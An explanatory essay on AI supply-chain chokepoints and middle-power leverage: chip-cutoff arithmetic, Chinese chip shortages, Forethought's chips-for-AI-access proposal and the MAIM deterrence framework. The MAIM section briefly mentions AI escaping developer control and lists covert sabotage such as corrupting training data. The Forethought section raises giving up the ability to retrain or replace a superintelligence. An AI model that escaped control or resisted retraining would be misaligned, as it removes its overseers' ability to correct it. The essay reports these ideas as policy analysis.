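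Selling ASML's DUV machines to China involves a similar tradeoff. The AI Futures Project notes that a Chinese factory that can buy an ASML machine has good commercial reasons to prefer it to a Chinese one. Continued sales therefore deprive Chinese toolmakers of the customers they need to improve. The sales also let China make more AI chips now and give its engineers machines to take apart. A complete ban like the one in the MATCH Act would reduce China's chip output sooner, but it would force SMIC to help make the domestic machines work. A ban is therefore better only if the next five years matter more than the following ten.

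Reversing a restriction does not reliably stop the target from adapting. The Pentagon signed its deal with MP in July 2025, after China had agreed to speed up licences and as magnet exports were recovering. The US government announced its support for USA Rare Earth and launched Project Vault early in 2026, during the truce. Carmakers may relax when magnets arrive on time, but officials who have seen factories close are harder to reassure. China extends its suspension of the October rules for only two months at a time, which keeps up the pressure in trade talks but also gives those officials a reason to keep spending.

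## Whether a lead in AI would weaken the chokepoints

Forecasts of how long it takes to replace Chinese magnets or Dutch lithography machines mostly assume that engineers will work about as fast as they did in the past. A state far ahead in AI might replace them sooner, because AI can do some of the engineering. But it has to find a replacement before a cutoff does serious harm, and a shortage of chips would slow its AI developers.

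### How quickly a chip cutoff would slow the leader

A cutoff stops the flow of new chips but not the stock already installed in data centres. If the stock would otherwise double every *d* months, then after *T* months without supply the leader has this fraction of what it would have had:

$$\frac{S_{\text{cutoff}}}{S_{\text{normal}}}=2^{-T/d}$$

In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. With *T* = 12 and *d* = 7, the fraction is 2 to the power −1.71, or about 30%. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that new capacity doubles every nine months, and with *d* = 9 the fraction is about 40%.

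The nine-month figure describes quarterly chip sales, and the total stock of chips can grow at a different rate. The two rates match only after a long period of steady growth, and sales grew about sixfold in 2023 before slowing to 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates give similar answers, however. The global stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a year without new chips would have left the leader with 33% of its expected computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which gives 38%.

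| Length of cutoff | Share left if capacity doubles every 7 months | Share left if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% |

The two-year figures may exaggerate the loss, since a lack of electricity or money could slow growth even without a cutoff.

The leader could also protect its best developers by giving them chips that other companies now use. Epoch AI points out that the top AI labs use only part of the world's AI computing power. A developer with a tenth of the national stock could double its share three times before running out of chips to take over, although the other users would suffer.

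Developers can also get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November, about 1.8 times as much as raw computing capacity did. Better software probably explains some of the difference. The leader would keep improving its software during a cutoff, but it would lose whatever part of the gain came from newer chips.

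### Why chips matter sooner than machines or minerals

If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, chip plants' output would stop growing, but the stock of chips would still increase by the same amount each month. The leader would then have this fraction of its normal computing power:

$$\frac{1+x}{e^{x}},\qquad x=\frac{T\ln 2}{d}$$

With *d* = 9, it would have 76% after one year and 45% after two, compared with 40% and 16% if Taiwan withheld the chips themselves. Even these estimated losses are probably too high. Chipmakers need months to install and test a new machine, so machines delivered just before the cutoff would still add to output. Chipmakers could also print better designs on old machines, or make AI processors on lines that now make phone chips.

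Shortages of most minerals would affect AI indirectly. A magnet shortage, for example, would first slow the companies that build chipmaking machines, then the plants that order those machines, and only later the data centres. A shortage of yttrium could act faster, because the yttrium coatings inside etching machines wear out and a plant without replacements might have to stop.

Magnet shortages closed car factories within weeks in 2025, much sooner than a chip cutoff would seriously delay an AI developer. But the losses fell on carmakers. Withholding magnets to change American AI policy therefore works only if the White House gives more weight to the car industry's complaints than to the AI policy.

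### Who would lead after a general cutoff

A war over Taiwan would stop chip deliveries to almost everyone. According to Epoch AI's earlier count, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If the world total is 100 units, 2.5-fold annual growth would normally add 150 units in a year.

Without Taiwanese chips, the United States would stay at about 72 units. China could still use Huawei's processors, but Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so its processors would add fewer than 4 units to China's 10. The American lead would shrink from about seven to one to about five to one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

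A general cutoff would slow AI everywhere without changing who leads. That might satisfy a government that wants to slow AI for safety reasons. It is less useful to a government that wants something from the leader, because the leader would have little fear of losing first place.

Sending the chips to a rival would be much more threatening. The United States would normally receive about 108 of the 150 new units. If Taiwan cut off the United States and sold half of those 108 to China, China would roughly catch up with the United States within a year, provided it had enough data centres and electricity to use them. But Taiwan has obvious reasons not to strengthen a state that claims its territory.

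### What shortages have done to Chinese developers

Nobody has cut the United States off from chips, so the best evidence of how a shortage affects AI developers comes from China. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that in November 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The United States had announced its restrictions on overseas data centres that same week. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access.

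Larger companies are slowing down too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Chips had become scarce even before the new rule. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

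These shortages delay new models but do not stop developers from making them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The causes include both chip shortages and American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that assumes a total loss of access, which has not yet happened.

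China has also found ways around the restrictions. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). That would be about two million chips at 700 watts each, the rating of Nvidia's H100, though probably fewer because newer chips use more power. The restrictions also forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient", one expert told the German broadcaster DW. Epoch AI estimates that in October 2026 the best model that anyone could download, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

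China has stayed close behind the United States in AI with about one-seventh of its computing power, so a chip cutoff might set the United States back by months rather than years. But Chinese developers can study and distil American models. The United States has nobody ahead to copy, so the same loss of chips might slow it down more.

### How AI could speed up substitution

To replace a missing input, engineers have to find a design that works, test it, and build the plants to make it. AI could help with several of these jobs. It can search for materials that need less dysprosium, or adapt a processor designed for TSMC so that Intel or Samsung can make it. It can write the software that controls a new machine and look for the causes of defects in a plant's production records. The chips already in the leader's data centres would keep running during a cutoff, so the leader could put a very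 large number of AI agents to work on the shortage.

Researchers' use of AI increased steeply in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. In mathematics, the share of new papers that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of new papers acknowledge using language models.

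These numbers measure AI use, and progress may not rise as fast. Spending that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the OpenAI trend cannot last long. Researchers may also be giving agents less valuable work as they use more of them, and some biologists may use language models only to edit their text. Still, AI already contributes to original research in mathematics, and a leader that suddenly lost its chip supply would have a strong reason to use the same tools for chip design.

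Mathematics and software are the easiest subjects for AI to speed up, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in minutes. But an engineer testing a new photoresist has to coat a wafer with it, expose the wafer, etch it and measure the result.

### What still takes physical time

The effect of faster research depends on how much of the job is research. Let *R* be the years of research and design in a replacement project, *P* the years of building and physical testing, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the research. If one follows the other, the total time is

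$$\text{Time}=\frac{R}{k}+P$$

Suppose a project would take ten years, four for research and six for physical work. If AI doubles the speed of research, the project takes eight years. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years, and even instant research leaves the six years of physical work.

AI would probably help least with minerals. Chemists already know how to separate dysprosium, so *R* is small, and most of the time goes into opening mines, building refineries and learning to run them. Adapting a chip for another company's factory is mostly design work, if the factory already exists and has spare capacity. A new EUV machine needs a lot of both design and physical work, including polishing and testing its mirrors. TSMC's plants in Arizona have taken four to five years each, even though the company already knew how to make the chips.

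AI can also reduce the time that physical work takes. A good simulation can rule out most designs before anyone builds them, and robots could build and run plants around the clock. But the United States does not lead in robots. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about two million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the Brookings Institution's *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Robots also need motors, which generally contain rare-earth magnets. If the United States automated its factories to end its dependence on Chinese magnets, it would at first need more of those magnets.

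Much of the disagreement about middle-power leverage is about how large *P* will be. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) to make the United States so dominant that it might produce 99% of the world's output. A country in that position would have replaced its foreign suppliers long before. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a few months' lead in AI would let the United States expand its industry enough to do without allies. Factory construction times support Leicht's view for the next several years, but they are much weaker evidence about a world in which robots build the factories.

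### Chips in exchange for frontier AI

Forethought proposes that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment. In return, they would get the best American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would threaten to supply China instead. Forethought accepts that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

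The United States might break a promise of access once it became powerful enough to manage alone. Forethought therefore suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The allies would also demand that the United States build its superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this would be hard, because the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the system, and other countries would need proof that it could never regain that ability.

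Other parts of the plan don't involve threats. Middle powers could host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in them. The companies would then lose money if Washington cut off their foreign customers, so they would have reason to lobby against it.

### Specialising in what AI needs

Two other proposals put more weight on being useful. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, sets out four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, pool resources with other countries, or hedge by using technology from several countries. The paper advises governments that specialise to choose one or two strengths, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and offer those companies' products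 to AI developers in exchange for long-term access to models or computing power. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as a warning about foreign takeovers.

It is hard for a government to know what to specialise in. ASML and TSMC took decades to reach their present positions, and Chatham House says it is an open question which companies will be their equivalents in the 2030s. A government that starts now could spend ten years on an input that AI developers no longer need by then.

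Leicht recommends looking for whatever becomes scarce as intelligence becomes cheap. Besides chips, he suggests robotics, industrial data and factories. In his view, AI multiplies a country's existing strength. If AI doubled the output of every factory that used it, an ally's factories would be worth twice as much to the United States. If the United States were in a close race with China, it might then trade model access and military protection for the use of German or Japanese industry.

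General industrial capacity is a weaker chokepoint than EUV machines, because many countries have factories and the United States could choose among them. But it is also harder to replace through one large project, and an ally could offer it without having to threaten anyone. Leicht's approach gives a country influence over a leader that wants help, but little protection against one that has decided it doesn't need any.

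### Sabotage instead of trade

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that does not depend on supplies. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power or escape the rival's control. If each side expects this, neither will make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

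The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Data centres would be difficult to defend. A state could bury them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. An enemy could also sabotage the site before it opened. To make the standoff safer, the researchers recommend putting data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and allowing inspections so that states do not attack ordinary commercial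 services by mistake.

Unlike a chip cutoff, sabotage targets the computing power a project already has, so it could stop a project that needs no more chips. It also carries a much higher risk of war, so it is a realistic option only for China or another great power, not for the Netherlands.

### Would the leader believe the threats?

The threat to supply China that Forethought describes is hard to believe from the countries with the most control over the chip supply chain. Taiwan would be strengthening the state most likely to invade it. The Dutch company ASML depends on an American light source, and past dealings with the Netherlands suggest that Washington expects cooperation and has ways to enforce it. Japan is under Chinese export restrictions. South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, may have the most freedom to change sides, but relies on American troops for protection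 from North Korea.

Cheap Chinese models also help these countries. Anyone can download them, so a country that loses access to American AI can use them instead without sending China any chips. This makes American pressure easier to resist, but it also means China has little reason to expect chips in return.

The United States would have to accept any kill switches, and it would be most willing to do so while it still needed its allies, which is also when they would have the least use for the switches. An ally that used one later would be attacking a nuclear-armed power, and probably its own protector.

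China's threat of sabotage is more believable, since it has capable hackers and nuclear weapons. But an attack cannot deter a target that does not know about it. If China sabotages a training run and the developer blames a software fault, China gains time without making the United States more cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, but the least dangerous attacks work best when nobody notices them.

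### Could the holders act together?

An AI chip needs all of its key inputs, so any one supplier country could disrupt production alone. In that respect, the suppliers need less coordination than oil exporters, who must all cut production together to keep the price high.

Middle powers need each other mainly to withstand the American response. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort to become more independent could bring licence conditions on AI chips, stricter cloud contracts, pressure through military alliances, or tariffs on semiconductors. It argues that middle powers' strengths in the supply chain "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because using them that way would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

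A halt by one country would also hurt the others. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, all of which depend on a Taiwanese factory. If Taiwan stopped production to protest an American policy, Japan would lose its chips too, whether or not it had agreed to the protest.

Chatham House thinks joint action works best among states that face the same threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no such arrangement yet. The EU joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June 2026 only after France dropped its opposition, and European governments still compete to host data centres. Washington may also try to stop a separate bloc from forming. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says Pax Silica members cannot also join "duplicative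 initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not known whether the department sent it.

### When to make the threat

A cutoff becomes less effective the longer the holder of a chokepoint waits to impose it. Suppose an ally fears what the United States could do with ten times its present capacity to run AI agents. At the recent growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the United States would reach that capacity in about 18 months. Suppose also that during a cutoff it could still increase the work each chip does by 1.8-fold a year, which is optimistic because some of that gain comes from new chips.

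| When the cutoff starts | When the United States reaches ten times its present capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Now | After about 48 months | 30 months |
| In 12 months | After about 28 months | 10 months |
| In 18 months | After 18 months | None |

An early cutoff is therefore far more effective, but the ally would have to explain what the United States had done to deserve it. Nobody can say exactly how much computing power would make a country dangerous, and a data centre that trains a dangerous system may look like one that serves chatbots. If the ally threatened to stop shipments once the United States reached "superintelligence", the two sides would argue about whether it had. The same uncertainty affects MAIM, in which a state can expect an attack as soon as any rival judges its project too risky.

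Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Forethought likewise expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Early bargaining makes sense for a trade, since both sides can agree on access while each still needs the other. Early bargaining is harder to arrange around a threat, because a threat needs a clear event to trigger it.

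A ban on foreign access would be such an event, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how one might unfold. According to Brookings, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. If Taiwan had stopped all chip shipments for that time, the United States would have ended the dispute with about 5% less computing power than it would otherwise have had.
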